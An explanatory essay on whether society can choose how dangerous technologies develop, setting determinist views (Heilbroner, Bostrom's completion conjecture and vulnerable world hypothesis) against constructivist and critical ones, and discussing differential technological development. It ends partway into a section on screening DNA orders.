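# Technological determinism and existential risk: can society choose how advanced technologies develop?

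## What technological determinism claims and why it matters for existential risk

Technological determinism is a family of claims that technology develops by its own logic, largely beyond social choice, and that it shapes society more than society shapes it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Determinism matters to the study of existential risk because most of the risk in published estimates comes from technologies that nobody had yet built, at least in their dangerous form, when the estimates appeared. People who think these technologies will arrive whatever anyone decides will put effort into preparing for them, while people who think society still has a choice can also consider other options, including not building them.

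### Why the estimates depend on future technology

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. His definition covers extinction, but also a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a worldwide tyranny that never ends. These outcomes differ from ordinary catastrophes because they are permanent. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, but it does not meet the definition because Europe recovered.

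Toby Ord, also a philosopher, gave some of the best-known estimates in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. He estimated the risk from artificial intelligence at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000, and from all natural hazards together, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000. These are one person's judgements, and Ord warned that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. Even errors of that size would leave the risk from AI well above the risk from nuclear war.

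Each of the larger figures is the probability that someone builds the dangerous technology multiplied by the probability that catastrophe follows if they do. For AI, Ord started from a roughly even chance that systems able to outperform humans at almost every task would be developed this century. An overall risk of 1 in 10 then implies about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if such systems are built. Halving either probability would halve the risk. Working only on the second makes sense if no one can influence the first, but otherwise it neglects one of the two ways to reduce the risk.

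### Two claims under one name

Technological determinism combines the claim that technology follows its own course with the claim that it shapes the society that uses it. A person can hold either claim without the other. Someone might believe that electric lighting was bound to appear in any industrial country but changed politics very little. Someone else might believe that voters and planners freely chose the private car, which then determined how their cities grew. Many definitions mention only the second claim. For example, Swer (2014), in *Determining technology*, describes determinism as the idea that technological development is a key force, or the key force, behind social change. The first claim matters more for existential risk because it bears on whether anyone can prevent or redirect a dangerous invention.

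For both claims, writers usually cite Karl Marx's aphorism that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. MacKenzie, in *Marx and the Machine*, calls it a succinct summary of technological determinism but a misleading guide to Marx, whose long discussion of machinery in *Capital* suggests a different view. The aphorism has nevertheless framed the debate. Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, took it at face value and examined the two claims in turn.

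On the first, Heilbroner, an American economist, thought that technology advances in one main sequence, so a society cannot reach the steam-mill before the hand-mill, or nuclear power before electricity. His evidence was that inventors often arrive at the same thing independently, most advances are small steps beyond what already exists, and scientists can predict in general terms what technology will be capable of decades ahead. He expected a sequence because builders cannot apply knowledge that nobody has, and because they also need materials, skills and supplying industries. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven device in antiquity, but it remained a toy. A useful engine needs large iron cylinders made with reasonable accuracy, and Matthew Boulton and James Watt still struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder in the eighteenth century.

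This is a good argument about prerequisites, and it explains why nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. It does not show that a society with all the prerequisites must take the next step, and Heilbroner did not claim that it must. He limited the sequence to societies that want to develop a technology of production, and he conceded that it is easy to mistake the order in which things happened for the order in which they had to happen. He also thought that incentives and policy partly direct where technology advances. For example, manufacture with interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but did not catch on in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

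Heilbroner was again cautious about the second claim. The steam-mill required workers who came to a factory and kept its hours, and managers to coordinate them, so the technology did impose a pattern on working life. But the Soviet Union ran much the same machinery as the capitalist countries under a different political order. Heilbroner suggested that Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial *manager*. Heilbroner called his own position "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from William James.

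### Bimber's three readings

The political scientist Bruce Bimber found three readings of "technological determinism" in the literature. His essay appeared in Smith's *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), a collection that also reprinted Heilbroner.

The strictest reading, called *nomological* (from the Greek for law), is that the present state of technology and the laws of nature allow only one future course of social change. On this reading, the steam-mill had to produce industrial capitalism, whatever people believed or wanted.

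On the *normative* reading, people lose control of technology because they have adopted efficiency as their only standard. For example, if a roads department ranks proposed routes only by minutes saved and ignores the neighbourhoods in the way, the resulting network will look as if nobody chose it, even though the department could change its standard at any time.

The *unintended consequences* reading is that technologies have effects people did not foresee and so did not choose. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as safe refrigerants, and researchers did not work out until the 1970s that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

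Bimber argued that only the nomological reading should be called technological determinism. According to The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, a blog review of the collection, he also found such a theory of history implausible and urged scholars to drop the word. Swer objects that hardly anyone has ever held the nomological view, so Bimber's definition excludes most of the thinkers whom others call determinists. The objection seems right. The same review treats Heilbroner's essay as representative of the nomological account, yet Heilbroner's reservations about politics and incentives fit it badly. Most writers use "determine" more loosely to mean shape or limit, and in that sense determinism comes in degrees. The two readings that Bimber set aside also matter for existential risk, because institutions can give up control that they could take back, and even a society with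 full control over what it builds may fail to foresee the effects.

### The constructivist reply

Social constructivists in technology studies hold that the interests and disagreements of social groups determine what form a technology takes and even what counts as its working well. Their standard example is the bicycle. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) describes its development as alternating variation and selection, with many designs competing at once and no single line leading to the modern bicycle.

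Pinch and Bijker think hindsight distorts the familiar history of the bicycle, which runs from the high-wheeled penny-farthing through Lawson's Bicyclette to the low, chain-driven safety bicycle. Lawson's machine failed commercially, while manufacturers were selling some of the modified high-wheelers, such as the Facile of 1879, that later histories treat as curiosities. To explain why some designs survived, Pinch and Bijker look for the "relevant social groups", each made up of people who attach the same meaning to the artefact. These groups included people who threw stones at cyclists and women who wanted to cycle. In 1885 a magazine advised one young woman that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way of reaching church.

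The air tyre shows how such groups settle a design. *The Social Construction*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, summarises the episode. Dunlop offered the tyre as a cure for vibration. Many people thought it ugly and impractical, and sporting cyclists did not care about vibration. The cyclists accepted the tyre because it made them faster, which Dunlop had not set out to do.

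A determinist could fairly reply that cyclists took the diamond frame and air tyre for granted by about 1898, and that the faster design would perhaps have won wherever people had rubber, chains and decent roads. We can't settle the matter from one run of history. The example also shows social shaping without social choice, since cyclists, manufacturers and critics all influenced the tyre's success but no person or public body decided on it. According to the publisher's summary of the collection that Smith edited, historians who look closely generally regard technologies as social products that are open to democratic control. The case studies support the claim that technologies are social products better than the claim that they are open to democratic control.

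### Five things a society might choose

Heilbroner wrote about broad stages of production, and Pinch and Bijker about the design of one machine. Both could be right, because "choosing a technology" covers at least five choices. A society might choose *whether* anyone builds the technology, *when* it arrives, in what *order* relative to other technologies (a weapon before or after the defence against it, for example), what *form* it takes, and *who controls and uses it*. Determinism can be true of some of these choices but not others, as the history of nuclear fission illustrates.

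Technological determinism looks close to true for the discovery of nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, found the evidence in December 1938 while bombarding uranium with neutrons. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had done similar experiments in 1934 and had almost certainly split uranium atoms without recognising it. When the news spread in January 1939, laboratories in several countries confirmed the result within weeks. So many laboratories had neutron sources and uranium that it is hard to imagine physicists missing fission for long.

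The case for technological determinism looks weaker for the atomic bomb. The United States spent about two billion dollars building one during the Second World War, while the German army decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to matter and gave up. Some state would probably have built one eventually. But the bomb was ready by July 1945 in large part because of the war, and a peacetime government might have taken many more years to fund one.

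The order in which nuclear technologies appeared was partly fixed. A plutonium bomb needs a reactor to make the plutonium, so the reactor had to come first. But nothing in physics required the bomb to come before the nuclear power station, the first of which began supplying a public grid in 1954, in the Soviet Union. Reactor designs also varied by country. American companies built reactors cooled with ordinary water, British engineers preferred gas and graphite, and Canadian engineers used heavy water.

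Control and use of nuclear weapons varied most. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and no state has exploded one in war since August 1945. Treaties, alliances, deterrence and luck all contributed to these outcomes, which did not follow from the physics of uranium. Historians disagree about how much each factor mattered.

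Which of the five matters most depends on the danger. For nuclear weapons, control and use have mattered most, because the weapons do nothing until someone fires them. For a technology that could cause a catastrophe in its first test, or that its makers could not control, whether and when anyone builds it would matter most.

### Inevitable, likely, hard to stop, costly to forgo

Four descriptions often stand in for one another in arguments about dangerous technology. A little notation separates them. Let *p₀* be the probability that someone builds the technology if nobody tries to prevent it, and *p₁* the probability if a government or group of governments does try. Let *H* be the expected harm from the technology, *B* its expected benefit, and *C* the cost of the attempt. The attempt is then worth making if

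(*p₀* − *p₁*) × (*H* − *B*) > *C*.

A technology is *inevitable* if *p₀* and *p₁* both equal 1 for every possible attempt to prevent it. The left side is then zero, and any effort spent on prevention is wasted. A technology is *likely* if *p₀* is high, whatever the value of *p₁*. A forecast that a technology will probably exist by some date usually assumes that people will go on behaving roughly as they do now, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if they changed course. A technology is *hard to stop* if lowering *p₁* by much requires a large *C*, for instance because many countries would have to agree. It is *costly to forgo* if *B* is large. A large *B* is a reason to want the technology, but it becomes a constraint only when those who abstain lose out to those who do not. This pressure is central to the political scientist Allan Dafoe's account of military and economic competition.

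Partial success can therefore be worthwhile. Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty lowers the probability of a dangerous technology from 95 to 85 per cent. The technology is still likely, but if its expected harm far exceeds its expected benefit, a reduction of ten percentage points may justify a very large expense.

The inequality leaves out time, so delay has to be considered separately. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that continued research will eventually yield every important basic capability that is possible. If that is true, permanent prevention is futile for as long as research continues, but delay can still be worthwhile. Twenty extra years would be valuable mainly if people used them to develop defences or better institutions. Attempts at delay would always be futile only under the stronger claim that people cannot influence when a technology arrives.

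Both mistakes do harm. People who wrongly think they have a choice may work for years on a ban that cannot succeed and neglect protective measures that could. If only the careful developers hold back, less careful ones may build the technology first. People who wrongly think they have no choice dismiss bans, delays and alternative designs without examining them. Their belief can also be self-fulfilling, since governments rarely try to prevent what they regard as certain. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that even if technology does not drive history, influential people's belief that it does has real consequences.

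Science policy researchers Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling argue that power over technological choices is concentrated among groups that find the appearance of determinism convenient (University of Sussex, *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece*, 2026). Dotson (2015) links determinism's antidemocratic slant to "permissionless innovation", the Silicon Valley doctrine that companies should be free to introduce new technologies without prior approval. These are reasons to scrutinise claims of inevitability, particularly from those who profit by them, but they do not show that the claims are false, since a company can have an interest in saying something true.

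Heilbroner tied the force of technological determinism to a particular period of history, when technical change had been unleashed but the agencies that might guide it were still rudimentary. He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967. If he was right, how far technology follows its own course depends partly on the institutions people have built to direct it, and may differ from one decade or technology to the next.

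## Does existential-risk theory assume that every technology will be built?

Existential-risk researchers rarely claim outright that every possible technology will be built. The closest claim in their literature is Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which critics have cited as evidence that the field is determinist. The conjecture allows more room for choice than its name suggests, but some of the field's best-known work does start by assuming that dangerous technologies will arrive.

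### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009) conjectured in *The Future of Humanity* that if research and development do not "effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". According to the EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Technological completion conjecture*, he proposed the conjecture again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The entry's paraphrase covers all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow, which is a much stronger claim because it leaves out "important" and "basic". Bostrom presented the conjecture as a bolder form of the expectation that *most* of the important capabilities will arrive in the long run if development continues on a broad front. He added that a reader might find the idea plausible without thinking it strictly true.

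The condition concerns research as a whole, which would cease if humanity died out, civilisation collapsed for good, or every country gave it up. If governments ban one line of work and laboratories carry on with everything else, the condition still holds, and the conjecture implies that someone will obtain the banned capability anyway. Bostrom argues that general progress eventually reaches even the capabilities nobody pursued. Researchers may find an indirect route, or better instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that it takes very little effort. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where people pour determines which piles rise first, but the whole box eventually fills if they keep pouring.

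This argument works better for neglected technologies than for prohibited ones. Once a neglected technology becomes easy, a single curious researcher can develop it. Developing a prohibited one also requires a willingness to break the law and the ability to avoid detection, and governments can tighten enforcement as the science gets easier. The analogy of sand in a box leaves out any attempt to keep the sand out of one corner. Bostrom acknowledged that the conjecture would be false if an important capability depended on a technology that people could develop but never did, even though research continued. A permanent ban would have this result. The conjecture would also be false if some physically possible technology were too difficult to develop, however much effort people made.

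The phrase "important basic capabilities" limits the claim further. A capability is something people are able to do, whatever design they use to do it. The conjecture therefore covers the ability to release energy from the atom, but not the choice between gas-cooled and water-cooled reactors. Bostrom allowed that technical development might branch at certain points and lead to quite different systems. He even thought his view was consistent with a rerun of history in which the Industrial Revolution never happened. But he gave no test for which capabilities are important or basic. This makes the conjecture hard to refute, because a defender can always describe a missing capability as unimportant or as still to come.

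Bostrom also pointed out that obtaining a capability does not mean using it. Of the five choices a society might make about a technology, the conjecture settles only *whether* anyone builds it, and only for broad capabilities. He thought that the results of completion might depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and cultures in place when they do, and chance.

### How long "eventually" can be

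The formal statement of the conjecture contains no date, and in the surrounding discussion Bostrom wrote only of what will happen "eventually" or "in the long run". A simple calculation shows how much this leaves open. Suppose that in each year there is a probability *h* that someone invents a certain technology, given that nobody has done so yet. The probability that it remains unbuilt after *t* years is then

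(1 − *h*)ᵗ.

If a technology has a 5 per cent chance of being built each year, the probability that it remains unbuilt after a century is only 0.6 per cent. If the yearly chance is 0.5 per cent, that probability is 61 per cent. After a thousand years, even the second technology has less than a 1 per cent chance of remaining unbuilt, so both will almost certainly be built eventually.

A policy that lowered the yearly chance of a technology being built from 5 to 0.5 per cent would be compatible with the completion conjecture, and would probably prevent the technology from being built during the lifetime of everyone now alive. Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk cover the next hundred years, and over that period the conjecture is almost no guide to which technologies will appear.

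The calculation also assumes that the yearly chance stays constant. If it starts at 5 per cent and halves every decade, perhaps because governments get better at enforcing a ban, the technology has about a 47 per cent chance of never being built, even if research continues indefinitely. Bostrom used the same mathematics to consider whether civilisation might collapse and recover in an endless cycle, and concluded that the cycle must eventually break unless the chance of breaking it falls towards zero fast enough. The completion conjecture needs a similar condition. General scientific progress tends to raise the yearly chance of an invention, while better institutions might lower it, and the conjecture doesn't establish which effect will be larger for a given technology.

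Bostrom had very long periods in mind. He asked people who doubt that some difficult technology will ever exist whether they would still doubt it given 200 years, or 10,000. The question is reasonable in an essay about the whole future of humanity, but it does not help a government decide whether to fund a line of research next year.

### Permanent stagnation

The end point of completion is technological maturity, the state in which humanity is capable of economic productivity and control over nature close to the physical maximum. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) summarises the typology of existential catastrophes that Bostrom built around this idea in 2013. Humanity might die out before reaching maturity, collapse or stagnate and never reach it, reach it in an irredeemably flawed form such as a permanent tyranny, or reach it and then be ruined before fulfilling its potential.

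Bostrom lists permanent stagnation as a possible catastrophe, so he cannot believe that completion is certain. He can still believe the conjecture, because it applies only if research continues.

He does think it unlikely that humanity would stop on purpose. Bostrom described four obstacles to giving up technological development:

- Enough people would have to turn against it to overcome what looks like an inexorable process of research and innovation.
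- The decision would have to bind every country and every underground movement.
- It would have to survive attempts to reverse it for tens of thousands of years.
- The means of enforcing it, such as mind control or total surveillance, would have to leave the human condition basically unchanged, or humanity would not have stood still after all.

These obstacles are so large because the question was whether humanity might stay near its present level forever. A group of governments that wanted to keep one technology unbuilt for thirty years would face much smaller ones. It would need agreement from the countries able to build it, not from everyone on Earth, and the agreement would have to last for decades rather than millennia.

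Even a permanent halt is conceivable under some political arrangements. In a shorter essay also titled *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom observed that countries that stopped growing in the past risked invasion, or pressure to reform, from countries that had not. A "singleton", his term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, would have no outside competitor and could perhaps use new surveillance technology to prevent revolt. So his doubts about a halt depend on how the world is governed as well as on the nature of technology.

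### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. He argues that if research continues and the urn contains a black ball, someone will eventually draw it, and the invention cannot then be undone.

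Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found a way to cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. In this scenario, Szilard could not persuade many colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If the government closed the physics departments, the expelled students would try to guess the reason, and some would succeed. Scientists abroad would find the method for themselves. Secrecy and a research ban would both fail within a fairly short time.

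Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is also conditional: if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from committing acts that nearly everyone condemns. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People and states also have widely varying motives, and a few would be willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

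"Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. This is well short of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He divides the possible vulnerabilities into four types.

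| Type | How devastation comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and developers go ahead because they misjudge it | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | A nuclear bomb that needs only glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to do enormous damage | Nuclear arsenals that favour whichever side strikes first |
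| 2b | Very many people have incentives to do slight damage that adds up | A climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases |

The urn metaphor makes invention look more automatic than it is. If people keep reaching in, they will draw every ball, whatever their motives. In the simplest version, they also cannot tell a ball's colour until it is out, so they cannot choose to leave a black one behind. Bostrom recognised these limits and suggested changes to the metaphor. The balls might have textures that hint at their colour. Elastic bands might join some of them, so that drawing one pulls out others. A crowd of prospectors might replace the single hand, all reaching in for "gold and glory, and citations". These changes leave more room for choice, because prospectors who feel a suspicious texture might leave that ball in the urn, particularly if someone changes the rewards.

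### Stopping everything and stopping something

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, and establishing extremely effective policing or effective global governance. He rejects a general halt to technological development. Because he counts ideas, organisational techniques and institutional designs as technology, a complete halt would mean ending almost all inventive activity everywhere, which he considers "hardly realistic". Even if people could achieve it, he argues, permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

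Bostrom is much more favourable to selective restriction. He gives the example of laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium. Any technique that yields weapons-grade material with less energy or a smaller plant removes a barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. He advises against working on laser isotope separation, bioweapons, or forms of geoengineering that would let individuals alter the climate on their own. He adds that people should think twice before speeding up enabling tools such as DNA synthesis machines. Even if every bad technology is bound to arrive eventually, he thinks a short delay can be worthwhile.

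Delaying a technology does not remove a vulnerability that lasts indefinitely, so Bostrom turns to policing and global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI software monitors the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects suspicious activity. He wrote that he had not settled whether such a system would be desirable overall. Whether people can prevent a technology from being built matters here, because societies that can do so may not need to watch everyone who might use it.

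### The charge of determinism

Cremer and Kemp, themselves researchers on catastrophic risk, criticise what they call the "Techno-Utopian Approach", which they see as the field's founding and most influential school. It combines transhumanism (the view that it is valuable for humans to become, or give way to, technologically enhanced beings), total utilitarianism (the view that people should maximise the total amount of well-being) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should determine some choices). They describe the school as an ideal type, so an author can belong to it without accepting every part.

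Cremer and Kemp first object that the school often treats dangerous technologies as exogenous, meaning that they come from outside the system under study. Astronomers can treat an asteroid this way because no human decision put it on its course. But an engineered virus exists only because someone funded the research and someone else carried it out, and either might have decided differently.

Cremer and Kemp think that treating a technology as inevitable leads researchers to study its hazards and neglect the political and economic pressures that produce them. Climate scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) analyse a risk as a combination of the hazard, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability, and the dangers of the response. If a technology is bound to come, there seems little point in reducing exposure to it, and even less in examining the pressures behind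 it.

Cremer and Kemp also argue that the school dismisses stopping technologies too quickly. Its leading writers attribute most of the risk of extinction to emerging technologies but rarely ask how to prevent those technologies. For example, Ord names AI as the largest source of existential risk, yet Cremer and Kemp find that his recommendations favour research on making advanced AI safe over delaying it, halting it or putting it under democratic control. They cite a treaty against hostile weather modification as evidence that states can hold a technology back, and they see no reason to think bans are less workable than carefully changing the order in which technologies are invented, as the school prefers.

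Finally, Cremer and Kemp cannot tell whether the school's authors believe that people *cannot* stop dangerous technologies or that they *should not*. An author might honestly doubt that control is feasible, but one who regards technological maturity as the goal, and failure to reach it as an existential catastrophe, also has a reason to want development to continue. Cremer and Kemp suspect that this preference influences the school's authors, because the same field is often willing to stop dangerous biological research. They suggest that AI is central to the techno-utopian future, while experiments that make viruses more dangerous are not.

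### How well the charge fits

Bostrom does consider human causes, so the charge that he ignores them is too strong. His semi-anarchic default condition describes political institutions, and two of his four types of vulnerability arise from incentives. He also imagines that the leaders of the wartime bomb project had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that another ten years of study could have settled the matter. He thinks they would have wanted the world to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would not. In this example, rivalry drives the development of the technology as well as its use.

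Still, Bostrom says much more about which technologies might be invented than about who funds their invention. He treats the companies, armies and research funders that decide which technologies to pursue mainly as a crowd searching for whatever can be discovered. His two general remedies, policing and global governance, mostly deal with what people do once a technology is possible. Cremer and Kemp have identified a real gap here, which researchers could fill without giving up the rest of the theory.

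Cremer and Kemp's critique blurs Bostrom's distinction between ending all technological development and stopping particular technologies. They cite the 2019 paper for the view that halting dangerous developments is "outright impossible". They also write that he considers it "hardly realistic" to discontinue *certain* technologies, citing a magazine version of the argument. In the journal paper, Bostrom applied "hardly realistic" to ending technological development altogether, and went on to say that it can make sense to give up particularly perilous lines of work. The paper's passage on laser enrichment does not fit the critique's account of his view.

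The charge could mean that society cannot prevent a technology or that it should not. In the inequality for when prevention is worth attempting, "cannot" means that no reasonable effort would bring the probability *p₁* much below *p₀*. "Should not" means that the benefit *B* exceeds the harm *H*, so prevention would be a mistake even if it took no effort. Historians can test the first claim by studying what happened when governments tried to stop a technology, while the second depends partly on values. Bostrom gives both reasons against a general halt, and they are easy to confuse, but neither automatically applies to a ban on a single technology.

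But the comparison with biology does not prove that utopian hopes are responsible. Someone with no interest in posthuman futures could be more reluctant to stop AI than experiments on dangerous viruses because they think AI offers larger medical and economic benefits. Bostrom's ethics also gives little reason to hurry. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who accepts that calculation has strong reasons to fear permanent stagnation, but almost no reason to refuse a delay of a few decades that makes people safer.

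Many people would reject the premise that stagnation is a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that the definition puts extinction by nuclear war in the same category as a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress. They expect most people to find this strange, and they are probably right, although they call for more surveys to check.

### Ord and MacAskill on stopping

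Like Bostrom, Ord opposes a complete and permanent halt to technological development. As Cremer and Kemp quote him, giving up further technology would "ensure our destruction at the hands of natural risks", since humanity would never learn to deflect every asteroid or survive every supervolcano. Cremer and Kemp reply that present technology and better use of resources might be enough, and that people could develop defences against asteroids without developing everything else.

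Ord's own figures further weaken the argument as a case against delay. He estimates the risk from all natural hazards together at 1 in 10,000 per century, so a natural catastrophe would take about a million years, on average, to end humanity's prospects. His argument counts against stopping for ever, but a pause of fifty years would add very little natural risk. *The Precipice* also recommends speeding up protective technologies when preventing a dangerous one may be too difficult. This is a judgement about feasibility, not a claim that every possible technology will be built. Ord also hopes that humanity, once safe, will take time for a "Long Reflection" on what future it wants, which would make little sense if people could not choose to wait.

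The philosopher William MacAskill does not assume that every technology will be built. In a chapter on stagnation in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he treats a long halt in technological progress as a serious possibility. He thinks progress could stall without anyone deciding to stop it, because new ideas are getting harder to find and falling birth rates may leave fewer people to look for them. He worries that it might stall when people can already make terrible weapons but cannot yet defend against them, and he compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who is not made safe by standing still. His argument concerns the point at which progress stops, so it would not apply to a decision to forgo the most dangerous weapons while continuing to work on defences.

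People often defend the field's neglect of bans by arguing that bans are unlikely to succeed and that limited money and effort should go elsewhere. Cremer and Kemp attribute this view to many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and cite Avital Balwit's *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* (2021). Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody has published a compelling analysis supporting the view, and that in practice it leads people to neglect stopping technologies, just as determinism would. They are right about the practical effect, but unlike a determinist, someone who sets bans aside as unworkable has to reconsider when a ban works.

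## Differential technological development and the choices it leaves out

Researchers who doubt that bans can work usually recommend differential technological development instead, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that they arrive in a safer order. This is compatible with Bostrom's completion conjecture, which leaves the order of arrival open. But order is only one of the five things a society might choose about a technology.

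### From Bostrom to defensive acceleration

People practiced differential technological development long before it had a name. During the Warring States period in China, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and taught threatened cities how to defend themselves. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, suggests that this may be the earliest attempt to speed up some technologies to reduce the harm from others.

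The term "differential technological development" comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that people probably cannot stop the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, because someone would break any ban. Some violations may be tolerable for a ban on chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single violation could be fatal with tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild. Bostrom thought people could still affect how fast each technology develops, and perhaps the sequence. In biotechnology, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons as much as possible.

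Twenty years later, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs et al., 2022), whose authors included Allan Dafoe and Anders Sandberg, set out the idea for people who fund and regulate research. Its model case was clean energy, which reduces the harm from fossil fuels if it becomes cheap early enough. The paper presented the approach as one way to generate policy options, alongside other kinds of governance. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renamed the approach. Sandbrink and colleagues divided risk-reducing technologies into three classes.

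*Safety technologies* modify the dangerous technology itself. *Governing biotechnology to provide safety and security* gives the example of genetic "kill switches", which limit how long an engineered organism can multiply and how far it can spread. *Defensive technologies* leave the dangerous technology unchanged but reduce the harm it does, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus. *Substitute technologies* provide the same benefit with less risk. For example, some researchers have proposed self-spreading vaccines for wild animals, which a virus carries from one animal to the next. A vaccine without the virus might protect the animals with less danger to everyone else.

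Timing matters within a single project too. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that require a code. According to Sandberg, the armed forces resented the locks, took years to adopt them properly, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. He concludes that safety features added late often achieve little.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, developed his own version in the essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin calls his position "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In a follow-up, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he favours technologies that make defence easier than attack without giving more power to a central authority, such as air filtering,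 early detection of outbreaks and secure software. He thinks the two aims are connected because free societies do best where defence is easy, and he expects easy attack to lead to a period of conflict and then rule by the strongest.

### The argument and a worked example

The case for differential technological development has five steps:

1. Some technologies could cause an existential catastrophe, and others could prevent or limit it.
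2. People cannot reliably keep every dangerous technology unbuilt for ever.
3. They can change how fast particular technologies develop, and so the order in which they arrive.
4. The risk is highest while a dangerous technology exists and the protection against it does not.
5. People should therefore shorten that period by delaying the danger, bringing forward the protection, or both.

Bostrom used the second step to explain why he preferred reordering technologies to banning them, but the conclusion does not depend on it. Even if most bans succeeded, a shorter period of exposure would help whenever one failed. The conclusion does require the third step, which a strict determinist would reject.

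Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous technology arrives in year 10 and its protection in year 20. In each year between them, there is a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the protection works completely once it arrives, the total risk over a gap of *g* years is

1 − 0.98ᵍ.

| What people do | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Gap | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 years | 18% |
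| Bring protection forward by five years | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 years | 10% |
| Delay the danger by five years | Year 15 | Year 20 | 5 years | 10% |
| Delay both by ten years | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 years | 18% |
| Delay both by ten years and halve the yearly risk | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 years | 10% |

Delaying a dangerous technology and the technology that protects against it equally postpones the danger but does not change the total risk, because the gap between them is as long as before. At 3 per cent a year, a ten-year gap carries a total risk of 26 per cent. An equal delay reduces the total only if the yearly risk falls with calendar time, most likely because institutions improve. For example, if governments used a ten-year delay to agree on inspections that halved the yearly risk, the delay would help as much as halving the gap. If institutions got worse over those ten years, the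 delay would do harm.

Institutions might also be among the things to develop sooner. In a post announcing their paper, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues saw merit in defining technology broadly enough to include methods and institutional design. An inspection system would then count as a protective technology, and people could work on it directly instead of hoping that it improves with time.

The assumption of complete protection is generous. If the protection cut the yearly risk from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, the remaining risk would add up to about 18 per cent over the following century, as much as the whole original gap. Bringing such a protection forward would still save lives, but people would also need to keep improving it.

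### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists can order DNA online by sending a company the sequence they want. A person planning an attack could order parts of a dangerous virus the same way. Banning the trade would block much useful medicine and research, so the differential approach is to screen orders better before the danger grows.

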